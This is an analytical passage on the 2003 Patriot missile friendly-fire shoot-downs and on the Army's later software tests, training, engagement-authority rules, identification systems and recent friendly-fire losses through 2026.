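Army Research Laboratory staff evaluated human factors for the test and watched the unit prepare from fall 2005 to summer 2006. Soldiers completed the scheduled training events without reaching the required level of performance. Hawley criticized the training for low standards, unsuitable methods, weak feedback after exercises and too little attention to fighting air battles, the unit's main task in the test.

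Hawley writes that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent" during the test. The conditions included dropped tracks, badly matched tracks and lost network connections, and he considered them similar to those in Iraq. He does not give a count or say in which phase of the test they occurred. The phase matters because badly matched tracks need more than one source of tracks, and the Army could simulate only one battery. The badly matched tracks may have appeared when Patriot was linked to other systems.

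Planners often restricted or rewrote test events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley calls these "hollow tests", a Government Accountability Office (GAO) term for tests that take place but add little knowledge about the system.

When crews are poorly prepared, a bad test result is hard to interpret because the cause may be the software, the crews or both. To separate these causes, the Army could have run the same battles with ordinary and well-trained crews, each using the old software and the new PDB-6. If only the well-trained crews did well with PDB-6, training would be the weak point. If both groups kept shooting at friendly aircraft, the software or the information it supplied would need more work.

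Hawley's objection is weaker if the question is what would happen when the Army issued PDB-6 with its usual training. Poorly prepared crews were realistic for that purpose, unless this unit was worse than most. The friendly-fire incidents were therefore a serious warning about using PDB-6 with crews like these, though they cannot show that it was no better than its predecessor.

DOT&E's 2007 Patriot entry, its public account of the test, does not mention friendly fire. It describes "mixed performance" against cruise missiles and aircraft, and a marked improvement since 2002 in Patriot's ability to work with other air and missile defense systems. Hawley's statement that fratricides recurred therefore lacks public confirmation, but it deserves weight because his staff took part in the test and the Army published his report.

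The finding on training has better support. According to Hawley, the Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. DOT&E agreed, but limited the conclusion to "some Patriot operations" and added that the software had increased some operators' workload.

### The request to release PDB-6

After the test, the Army considered a conditional release, which would let units receive PDB-6 while work on known problems continued. Hawley writes that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support it on the promise that fixes would come later. The release request mostly omitted the human-performance and training problems and included the usual assurances that all was well with the system.

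The Army's rules made these problems easy to ignore. When a test exposed a fault in the equipment, the program manager had to produce a "get well" plan as a condition of release, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. Other commands were responsible for training, and the evaluator could tell them about a problem but judged that it had no authority to make them respond or produce a plan. Calling a problem a training issue therefore removed the requirement to fix it.

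There was a case for releasing the software anyway, because units would otherwise have kept the older version, and DOT&E's results suggest that PDB-6 worked better with other air defense systems. But the request could still have included the crews' problems. The Army could have released PDB-6 with a deadline for better training, or with limits on automatic fire until crews had completed that training.

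### The Pentagon's findings by year

DOT&E's later entries have titles such as *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* and *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. The AIAMD entries cover the network that now connects Patriot to other systems. The table gives the main public findings on identification and operators from selected US fiscal years, each of which starts the previous October.

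| Year | Main subject | Identification and friendly aircraft | Operators and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2002 test and Iraq war | Significant problems, not described; more joint exercises needed | No specific finding |
| 2005 | Flight tests | Simulators needed to load the system with targets, including friendly aircraft | No specific finding |
| 2006 | PDB-6 test under way | Simulators should model IFF | No specific finding |
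| 2007 | PDB-6 operational test | Mixed results against aircraft; better links with other systems | Some tasks exceeded the Army's training standard |
| 2008 | Anti-radiation missile tests | Flight test of improved classification failed because the targets failed | Operators made procedural errors |
| 2009 | PDB-6.5 developmental test | Some wrong classifications and engagements; Mode 5 untested | 18 of 102 critical tasks untested |
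| 2010 | PDB-6.5 operational test | First operational test to combine the pictures from two simulated batteries | System too complex for operators' abilities and training |
| 2011 | Review of the PDB-6.5 test | No thorough test of links with other systems | No representative soldiers in the retest of fielded software |
| 2012 | PDB-7 tests | Batteries had trouble combining their measurements to locate targets | Training inadequate; many experienced operators had left |
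| 2013 | PDB-7 final results | No thorough test of links with other systems | Training inadequate |
| 2014 | No new operational test | Joint exercises still needed | Training inadequate; no money to fix it |
| 2015 | PDB-8 development | Joint exercises still needed | Repeated the PDB-7 finding |
| 2016 | PDB-8 developmental test | Classification errors and too many IFF queries | Training software sometimes produced false alerts |
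| 2017 | PDB-8 operational test | Classified shortfalls in effectiveness | Training inadequate |
| 2018 | PDB-8 final results | Details classified | Training shortfalls continued; new problems in fitting the system to its users |
| 2022 | Integrated Battle Command System | Final assessment to be classified | Final assessment to be classified |
| 2023 | Integrated Battle Command System | Identification assessed; findings classified | Training and ease of use assessed; findings classified |

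The training problem clearly persisted, although the independent evidence for it comes from only four operational tests, of PDB-6, PDB-6.5, PDB-7 and PDB-8. The entries for 2014 to 2016 repeat results from the PDB-7 test. The unit that tested PDB-7 had lost many experienced soldiers to units about to deploy, so its results may make deployed crews look worse than they were. But they also show how easily a Patriot unit could lose its experts to transfers.

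DOT&E reported that in 2014 management decided to leave the training problem unfixed and "accept the risk to the operational test assessment," meaning the risk that the system would do badly in its next test. DOT&E did not say whether anyone had also weighed the danger to friendly aircraft.

Classification errors also continued. In ground tests of PDB-6.5, Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, fired at targets it should not have engaged, or failed to fire at those it should have, according to DOT&E's 2009 entry. DOT&E did not say that the wrongly engaged targets were friendly, and these were developmental tests, which are partly meant to find such faults before operational testing. But PDB-8 still showed some classification errors in 2015, so the Army had not solved the problem 12 years after the shoot-downs.

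In a separate trial of crew procedures for PDB-6.5, soldiers were to check 102 critical tasks, but a shortage of time and money left 18 untested. Of the other 84, the Army confirmed 19, made minor changes to another 19 and rewrote 46. DOT&E later found that procedures used against some threats in the operational test had reduced Patriot's performance.

The Army could not test Mode 5, the newer encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, during the PDB-6.5 developmental test because the Federal Aviation Administration was worried about some of the signals Mode 5 could transmit. In PDB-8, software faults caused Patriot to send too many IFF queries and made its IFF perform worse than in PDB-7. Excess queries can overload transponders, as they had in exercises before the war. The Army changed the software and planned to check the repair in the operational test, but the public results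 do not show whether it worked.

DOT&E listed mitigating false tracks and improving the identification of friendly and enemy forces among the aims of PDB-8. This is official evidence that false tracks were still a concern in 2016, but it does not show what caused them or whether one led to the loss of the F/A-18.

### Tests against anti-radiation missiles

Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. By 2006 the Army had not carried out a required flight test against a realistic target of that type. It had obtained a suitable target through the Navy, but officials diverted it to a higher-priority project.

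In a later tracking test, Patriot detected and followed such a target, and an operator manually classified it as an anti-radiation missile. DOT&E did not explain whether the computer had failed to recognize the missile or the Army now wanted a person to make that judgment. The Army corrected procedural errors the operators had made and planned to check the corrections and its improved classification software by intercepting two targets in December 2007, but both targets failed shortly after launch. In 2016, DOT&E reported that the Army had postponed another attempt until 2021 because it had no target.

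The missing test made it harder to know whether the Army could safely narrow the criteria that the RAF board had called too broad. Firing at a realistic missile target can show whether Patriot still recognizes a real threat, and flying friendly aircraft toward the radar can show whether it misclassifies them as missiles. The Army needs both tests because software that labeled every object a missile, or none, would still pass one of them.

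### The Integrated Battle Command System

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System connects Patriot radars and launchers with other air defense radars, and soldiers control them from shared operations centers. Its tests are therefore relevant to the Defense Science Board's complaint that a Patriot battery could be left to operate almost alone. In January 2022 the Army split the main operational test into two phases because of known software faults. Testers found more faults in the first phase, and the program changed the software before the second phase began that August. DOT&E planned to judge the system's defensive performance using only data from the second phase, which ended in October.

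This was a sensible way to assess the repaired software, but readers can learn little from the final judgment about how soldiers coped with the earlier faults. The assessment covered identification, training and how well soldiers could work with the system. DOT&E put all the findings in a classified report in March 2023, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shared picture reduced mistaken engagements.

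Testing continued in October 2025, when soldiers used IBCS to intercept cruise missiles, according to Defcros News' *Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) Successfully Intercepts Cruise Missiles in Key Test* (2025). Hitting a known target does not show whether the soldiers could have recognized a friendly aircraft among several tracks. The Army also planned more tests of a new 360-degree Patriot radar in fiscal 2026, after which DOT&E was to write another classified report.

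### The limits of testing

Even a well-run test may be too small to detect a rare but deadly error. If no friendly aircraft is shot at in *n* independent flights, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is about

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a new version of Patriot shoots down friendly aircraft less often than the one per 20,500 sorties in Iraq, testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a shoot-down. At a hypothetical 100 friendly flights per simulated battle, that would take 615 battles.

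A test in which crews make mistakes is more informative than one in which they make none. At the rate seen in Iraq, a test with 500 friendly flights would have only about a 2 percent chance of producing even one shoot-down, so the repeated fratricides that Hawley reported in 2006 would be very surprising if test conditions had been like those of the war. But testers deliberately create difficult situations, so their results are better for finding weaknesses than for predicting how often crews will make mistakes in combat.

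Simulators also reproduce only the problems that their designers include. If two real radars can create a false track by interfering with each other, a simulator may never show it. This is one reason to test Patriot in large exercises with many kinds of aircraft, sensors and weapons. DOT&E first suggested such tests in 2004, and the recommendation was still open in 2017.

Live firings use real equipment but give the crew too much warning. From 2012, DOT&E asked the Army to launch targets without notice at some point within a long period. In that year's PDB-7 firing, crews who were not supposed to know when the targets took off heard the launches over the range's communications network. A crew that expects a missile does not have to stay alert through hours of boredom, and it has little reason to doubt that the symbol that appears is a missile.

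Surveys cannot replace tests of operators' judgment. Hawley warned that operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know", so their opinions may miss its most serious problems. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still described surveys as "often the only means" of evaluating usability, workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys are reasonable for measuring fatigue or frustration, but exercises with false missile labels would test judgment more directly.

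DOT&E now has fewer people to press for such exercises. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an order in May 2025 that reduced its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

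## Which recommendations the Army adopted

After 2003 the Army rewrote Patriot's software, added confusing scenarios to crew training and started building a network to give its air defense units a shared picture of the airspace. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened crews' training or kept soldiers in console jobs longer. The fastest change came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire.

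In the table, "partly adopted" means the Army carried out only part of a proposal or had not finished the work. "Unknown" means the public record does not show whether the Army adopted the proposal.

| Proposal | Who made it | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules on when a battery may fire | RAF board, which criticized the self-defense rule | Air Force withdrew Patriot's engagement authority in 2003; similar limits remained in 2017 | Adopted |
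| More human control over engagements | Defense Science Board; Army Research Laboratory | More oversight of firing decisions by 2017; automatic mode kept | Partly adopted |
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | RAF board, which criticized the old criteria | New classification software; the criteria remain secret | Unknown |
| Reliable electronic identification | Defense Science Board | Move from Mode 4 to Mode 5; Patriot's IFF software still had faults in 2016 | Partly adopted |
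| Safe return corridors | Defense Science Board | No published rule for Patriot | Unknown |
| Gradual replacement of Patriot by MEADS | Existing Pentagon plan, which the Board reviewed | United States decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS | Not adopted |
| Shared air picture | Defense Science Board | Integrated Battle Command System in production; test findings on identification classified | Partly adopted |
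| Firing decisions in a Fire Coordination Center | Army, on trial in 2006 | Absent from later descriptions of Patriot | Unknown |
| Training with surprises | Defense Science Board; Army Research Laboratory | Scenarios based on 2003 added by 2017 | Partly adopted |
| More time to build expertise | Army Research Laboratory | No substantial increase by 2017 | Not adopted by 2017 |
| Longer service at the consoles | Army Research Laboratory | Postings still too short in 2017 | Not adopted by 2017 |

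### Permission to fire

When a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the rules let crews fire in self-defense at an apparent anti-radiation missile. After the second shoot-down, Hawley writes, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless the Air Force controllers above them specifically authorized the shot.

This rule would probably have saved the Tornado. The crew would have had to send a request by radio relay through the neighboring battery, and whoever received it could have asked which coalition aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem. If no answer had come in time, the battery would have had to hold its fire.

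The rule offered less protection against the mistake that killed White. According to Hawley, the tactical director did not intend to fire, and an officer who thinks an order only prepares the launchers has no reason to ask for permission. To prevent that kind of launch, batteries would also have had to leave automatic mode or keep their launchers on standby until they received approval. Hawley does not say whether they did either.

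The main drawback was the delay. Hawley thinks a crew facing a ballistic missile often has too little time to ask for approval first, and he writes that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The Army estimated that a crew in 2003 had about 90 seconds to detect and engage a short-range FROG-7. Suppose, with invented times, that the crew needs 30 seconds to find and report the missile and the controller needs another 30 seconds for each request. Approval for a single missile comes after 60 seconds, leaving 30 for the launch. If three missiles arrive together and the controller takes the requests in turn, the second approval comes just as time runs out and the third comes 30 seconds too late. The controller could approve all three at once, but only by accepting the computer's classification of all three.

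The invasion never tested this drawback, because there were no more ballistic missiles for Patriot crews to stop, which Hawley calls lucky. The crews also launched no more missiles, so the absence of further friendly-fire losses is weak evidence that the rule worked.

It is also unclear when the rule took effect. Riggs's sources said that Echo Battery still had authority to fire the day after White's death, when its radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Either the Air Force imposed the rule later, or its order had not reached Echo, which was out of contact with the ICC. Iraq fired few missiles in the whole war, so most or all of the 15 were almost certainly false. Echo's commanders decided on their own not to fire, but if they had decided to, a requirement for outside permission would have protected any aircraft nearby.

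### Engagement authority since 2017

In January 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. He also reported that the Army had changed Patriot's chain of command to add oversight of engagement decisions. He does not say who provides this oversight or what information they have, and the value of the oversight depends on both. On 2 April 2003 the ICC was already overseeing the batteries, but it had no radar and relied on the batteries' reports.

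Newer doctrine describes a more flexible arrangement. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a guidance paper labeled non-authoritative, the area air defense commander holds three separate powers: identification (deciding who a track belongs to), commitment (assigning a weapon to it) and engagement (permitting the shot). The commander may delegate these powers to regional or sector commanders, and the paper recommends delegating them to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement allow.

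Separating commitment from engagement addresses the confusion of 2 April 2003, when an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. But written rules on authority can keep the two decisions separate only if the equipment does too.

Delegation could also give the decision to someone with useful information. The Air Force paper says that a battle manager aboard an AWACS radar plane can act as a regional or sector commander. In 2003 an AWACS plane correctly identified White's aircraft as friendly, but the identification never reached Patriot's track of it. If the Patriot crew had needed permission from that plane to fire, the AWACS crew would have had a reason to compare the supposed missile's position with those of the friendly jets. They might still have missed the match, especially with only seconds to answer.

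The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the field manual for air and missile defense, likewise lets commanders decide how much authority to pass down and when. In its example, the leaders of Avenger teams, which operate short-range Stinger missiles, may receive authority to engage as an air battle intensifies. Patriot has a much longer range and can endanger far more aircraft, so the example does not show that a Patriot battery would receive the same authority.

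Self-defense is harder to interpret. The 2025 Air Force paper calls it a right inherent in all rules of engagement, which seems to conflict with the flat denial of 2003. But the paper adds that self-defense may not extend to defending others, which is Patriot's main job. A crew might therefore be free to shoot at a missile heading for its own radar but need permission to shoot at one heading for a camp a few miles away. The exact rules for Patriot are not public, and commanders can change them from one operation to the next. The best-supported description of the current rule is that higher command holds the authority to engage and may delegate it, though how often it does so for Patriot is unknown.

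The tighter rules only partly met the Defense Science Board's request for more human control. The Board wanted the people at the consoles to understand an engagement and control its major steps, but the Air Force gave the decision to controllers farther away. They may know more about friendly flights, but the crew still has to recognize a doubtful track and describe it accurately. If the crew reports "one ballistic missile inbound" without mentioning that the object is flying at the speed of a jet, the controller has little reason to question the report.

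In 2003 an Army center for lessons learned recommended operating Patriot manually, but the Army kept automatic mode. In a 2017 essay, Hawley describes automatic mode as one of Patriot's two operating modes and accepts that crews need heavy automation against a large missile raid. No public source shows which mode is now normal, or whether crews need special permission to use automatic mode when friendly aircraft are nearby.

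### New software and a second look at the label

The Army began planning software changes early. By October 2003, six months after White's death, an officer had briefed the Defense Science Board task force on a Patriot development plan that included a response to the lessons of Iraq. But the main corrective release, PDB-6, did not reach its operational test until more than three years after the shoot-downs.

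The Army changed the software, but it is less clear whether it followed the RAF board's reasoning and fitted the missile criteria to the threat in each theater. PDB-6 or its successors could have narrowed the criteria for every battery or given each battery a set suited to the country it is sent to, but the Army has published neither the criteria nor a description of how they changed.

Tests of later versions still showed classification errors. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators met situations they had not seen or trained for. The software changes may have made such errors rarer, but the Army could not rely on software changes alone.

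Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. Instructors now encourage trainees to query the system about a track and show them how to confirm or reject the system's classification and identification. In 2003 the Army had taught crews to trust the system and engage early, which contributed to both shoot-downs.

A query is most useful when the computer has put the wrong label on a real object, as in the official account of White's death. It is less useful if the track itself is false, as in Hawley's account, because the data the crew checks come from the same radar signals as the track. The data may then agree with the false track and make the crew more confident in the mistake.

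### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

When the Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, a replacement, Mode 5, was already in development. At its February 2004 meeting, the task force heard briefings on Mode 5 from Mark Cianflone of the Naval Air Warfare Center and on Mode 4's security from the National Security Agency.

The military had reason to both repair Mode 4 and introduce Mode 5, because the repairs could protect aircraft in the next few years, while Mode 5 could replace old equipment and encryption over a longer period. The Army was still correcting faults in Patriot's IFF software in 2016, and this slow progress supports the case for doing both.

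The proposal was partly adopted. The Pentagon chose a successor to Mode 4 and the Army worked on fitting it to Patriot, but no public test has shown that a Patriot battery now gets reliable answers from friendly aircraft.

Mode 5 also does not fix some of the weaknesses of 2003. New encryption would not have helped the Tornado, whose transponder had probably lost power, and a battery without the right codes cannot use any encrypted mode. In any mode, an aircraft is still in danger if the computer treats a missing reply as a sign that the aircraft is a missile. The Army has not said whether it removed that rule from the classification software.

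The Board also wanted safe return corridors because they do not depend on a transponder. The U.S. Air Force paper describes a similar measure in current doctrine for short-range weapons, base defense zones around airfields, with set procedures for identifying aircraft and for entering and leaving the zones. These zones extend only as far as the short-range weapons that defend the base, so they are not evidence of corridors through the much larger areas that Patriot covers. Planners may set up such corridors in their orders for a particular operation, but they do not normally publish those orders.

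### MEADS and its replacements

MEADS, the planned replacement for Patriot, was expected to improve on it with close links to other air defense systems and radar coverage in every direction, both of which mattered for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board advised a "conservative course" of keeping Patriot strong until each MEADS component was proven.

That caution proved justified in 2011, when the United States decided not to buy MEADS and Patriot remained in service. The Army continued to update Patriot's software and pursued the two improvements through separate programs.

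The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is meant to provide the links. In 2007, Hawley listed a follow-on integrated battle command system among the promising changes for air defense. The Pentagon approved IBCS for full-rate production in April 2023, a month after DOT&E finished its classified report on the main operational test.

Fifteen years after the Board's summary, the U.S. Army described much the same problem in its 2020 manual. The manual names separate command systems for Patriot, the higher-altitude THAAD interceptor and short-range weapons. It says that a "lack of commonality and unique system interfaces" made it harder for units at different levels to share an understanding of the battle, so people had to make sense of conflicting or ambiguous information themselves.

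IBCS would have helped most in 2003 if it had brought in evidence from outside Patriot. The battery that shot down the Tornado, whose own links had failed, might have reached the rest of the force by another route. On 2 April, the network would have had to match the object Patriot classified as a missile with the F/A-18 the AWACS plane identified as friendly. If it had shown them as two objects, operators would have seen a missile close to a friendly jet and might have either hesitated or hurried to protect the jet.

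A network can also spread mistakes faster. It could show a false missile track to units with other kinds of radar, whose operators may not know that only one radar detected it. Displays could reduce this risk by showing which sensors contributed to a track and which covered the same area but detected nothing. The test findings on identification are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how well IBCS handles this problem.

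A new radar, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor, is to provide the wider coverage. It would let a battery track an aircraft for longer, and an object that has been flying like an aircraft for some time is harder to mistake for a missile that has just appeared. The Tornado's alarming descent, for example, was only the last part of a return flight along a published route. But the longer track history would help the crew only if the software uses it or the display shows it.

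With a wider view, the battery will also track more friendly aircraft, and it could misclassify any of them. If the new radar doubles the number of friendly flights a battery tracks, the battery's error rate per flight has to fall by half to keep the danger the same.

### The Fire Coordination Center

In 2006, the Army tested a Fire Coordination Center, which was a quicker way to improve firing decisions because it moved them to the battalion's existing command post.

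Later descriptions suggest that this did not become Patriot's standard arrangement. A diagram in Hawley's 2017 essay still shows the launch decision being made in the ECS, with battalion headquarters coordinating several control stations. The 2020 Army manual does not include a Fire Coordination Center in its list of the force's main command systems. Neither source is about what happened to the center, so some battalions may have used one, perhaps under another name.

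The idea may have survived in IBCS, whose operations centers also give the people who control the weapons information from several sources. If so, the Army first tried the change by rearranging people and consoles, then waited well over a decade for new equipment before adopting it. It may have had good reason to wait until the centers had better data.

### Training and postings

In 2007 Hawley wrote that the air defense school had made progress toward fixing training problems. He expected schools and units to move from crew drills to deliberate practice and active thinking, and the Army to prepare soldiers better before tests of new Patriot software.

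Ten years later his verdict was much less favorable. The Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system. But it had mostly attached these changes to older courses, and it had not substantially increased training time for individuals or crews. It had not put the recommended new approaches into practice. Its routine personnel practices still moved soldiers out of hands-on air battle jobs before they became truly proficient.

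Hawley's statement that the Army had not adopted the new approach is more credible because he helped design it and would have liked to report its success. However, he may have undervalued partial changes out of disappointment, and he gives no figures for course lengths or postings in 2017. DOT&E still reported training shortfalls in its final results on PDB-8 in 2018, which supports his main point.

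The choice of scenarios may partly explain the disappointing result. In 2006 Hawley and his colleagues had warned against simply replaying the events of 2003, but the Army added incidents much like them. When later tests put crews in situations they had not trained for, the crews made the same kinds of mistakes as before. This fits the 2006 warning, although poor software or short training could also have caused it.

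The proposals the Army did not adopt were the most disruptive. An instructor can add a misleading track to an existing exercise without lengthening the course, but a longer course keeps soldiers away from their units. Longer postings interfere with promotions and transfers across the Army, and Patriot units could not have changed those personnel rules on their own. The easier changes were worth making, but a soldier who has learned to question a symbol still needs enough experience to judge whether it is correct.

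Army doctrine moved in the right direction, far from the old instruction to trust the system. According to the 2020 manual, commanders should expect short decision times, crowded airspace and "ambiguous air pictures", and they and their staffs must have the equipment and training to decide well in those conditions. The manual also calls for increasingly demanding drills and exercises, and for challenging certifications.

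The manual does not change Hawley's verdict, because it prescribes what units should do without giving evidence of their abilities. Its standard of "progressively stressing" drills could mean more ambiguous battles or just larger ones.

In 2017 Hawley still did not count Patriot units among high-reliability organizations, which perform consistently well in complex and unpredictable conditions. He noted that several such organizations had to build their own subcultures, often at odds with their parent organizations. For Patriot this might have meant keeping experts at the consoles when the rest of the Army expected them to move on. His essay gives no sign that the Army had made such an exception.

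### Friendly-fire losses since 2024

Between December 2024 and December 2026, friendly fire brought down at least five American fighters in the Middle East. No official account attributes any of these losses to a US Patriot battery, which is encouraging but not strong evidence that the reforms worked. If Patriot still targeted friendly aircraft in 2 of every 11 engagements, as in 2003, a run of 15 correct engagements would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.82¹⁵). But in a war with many more enemy missiles, such a run would be likely even if Patriot were just as dangerous to each passing friendly aircraft. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly flights within view of Patriot's radar, which the military has not published.

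The Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F on 22 December 2024 and narrowly missed a second, in circumstances similar to both Patriot incidents. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, too little challenge to decisions aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's data link kept dropping out and its IFF system sometimes failed to display Mode 5 replies, but the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not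 working. This is a warning for Patriot, because neither Mode 5 nor a well-staffed combat information center, the model for the Fire Coordination Center, prevented the mistake. Unlike Central Command after the Tornado shoot-down, the Navy's investigators criticized the decision to fire and held the commanding officer responsible, although they also found failures at several other levels. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting the ships' combat software and started 15 training initiatives. The Army also responded with new software and training, but the Navy stated the cost of its repairs within a year.

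Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists four F-15Es destroyed in the war by October, three of them by friendly fire.

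The evidence points more toward a fighter than a ground-based missile battery, although the phrase "air defenses" suggests the latter. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible...* (Rogoway, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles, based on three people familiar with initial accounts. Rogoway could not confirm the report but thought that the damage to one jet and the survival of all six crew members were consistent with the smaller missiles that fighters carry. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* also describes the fighter as the suspected source.

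Other accounts differ. Laird's opinion column, *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, describes Kuwaiti operators who misread a cluttered radar picture and engaged the jets. In December, an Associated Press report, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, a term broad enough to include fighters. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, but neither Central Command nor the Congressional Research Service names the weapon. The losses should not count as a Patriot incident unless an investigation finds that they were one.

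The attack on Kuwait resembled the kind of war the Defense Science Board had predicted, in which defenders face missiles and aircraft at the same time. Almost any aircraft over Iraq in 2003 was friendly, but a Kuwaiti pilot or operator in March 2026 had good reason to expect hostile aircraft and drones, so an unidentified track was more likely to be a threat. Coalition control of the air would no longer have been enough reason to hold fire, and the defenders needed to know where the American jets were.

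In the most recent loss, which did not involve ground-based air defense, an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a Central Command statement quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot ejected and was in good condition, and the full investigation was still under way two days later. Pentagon chief spokesman Sean Parnell announced at the same time that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so searches of official records for later Patriot incidents will need to include both terms.
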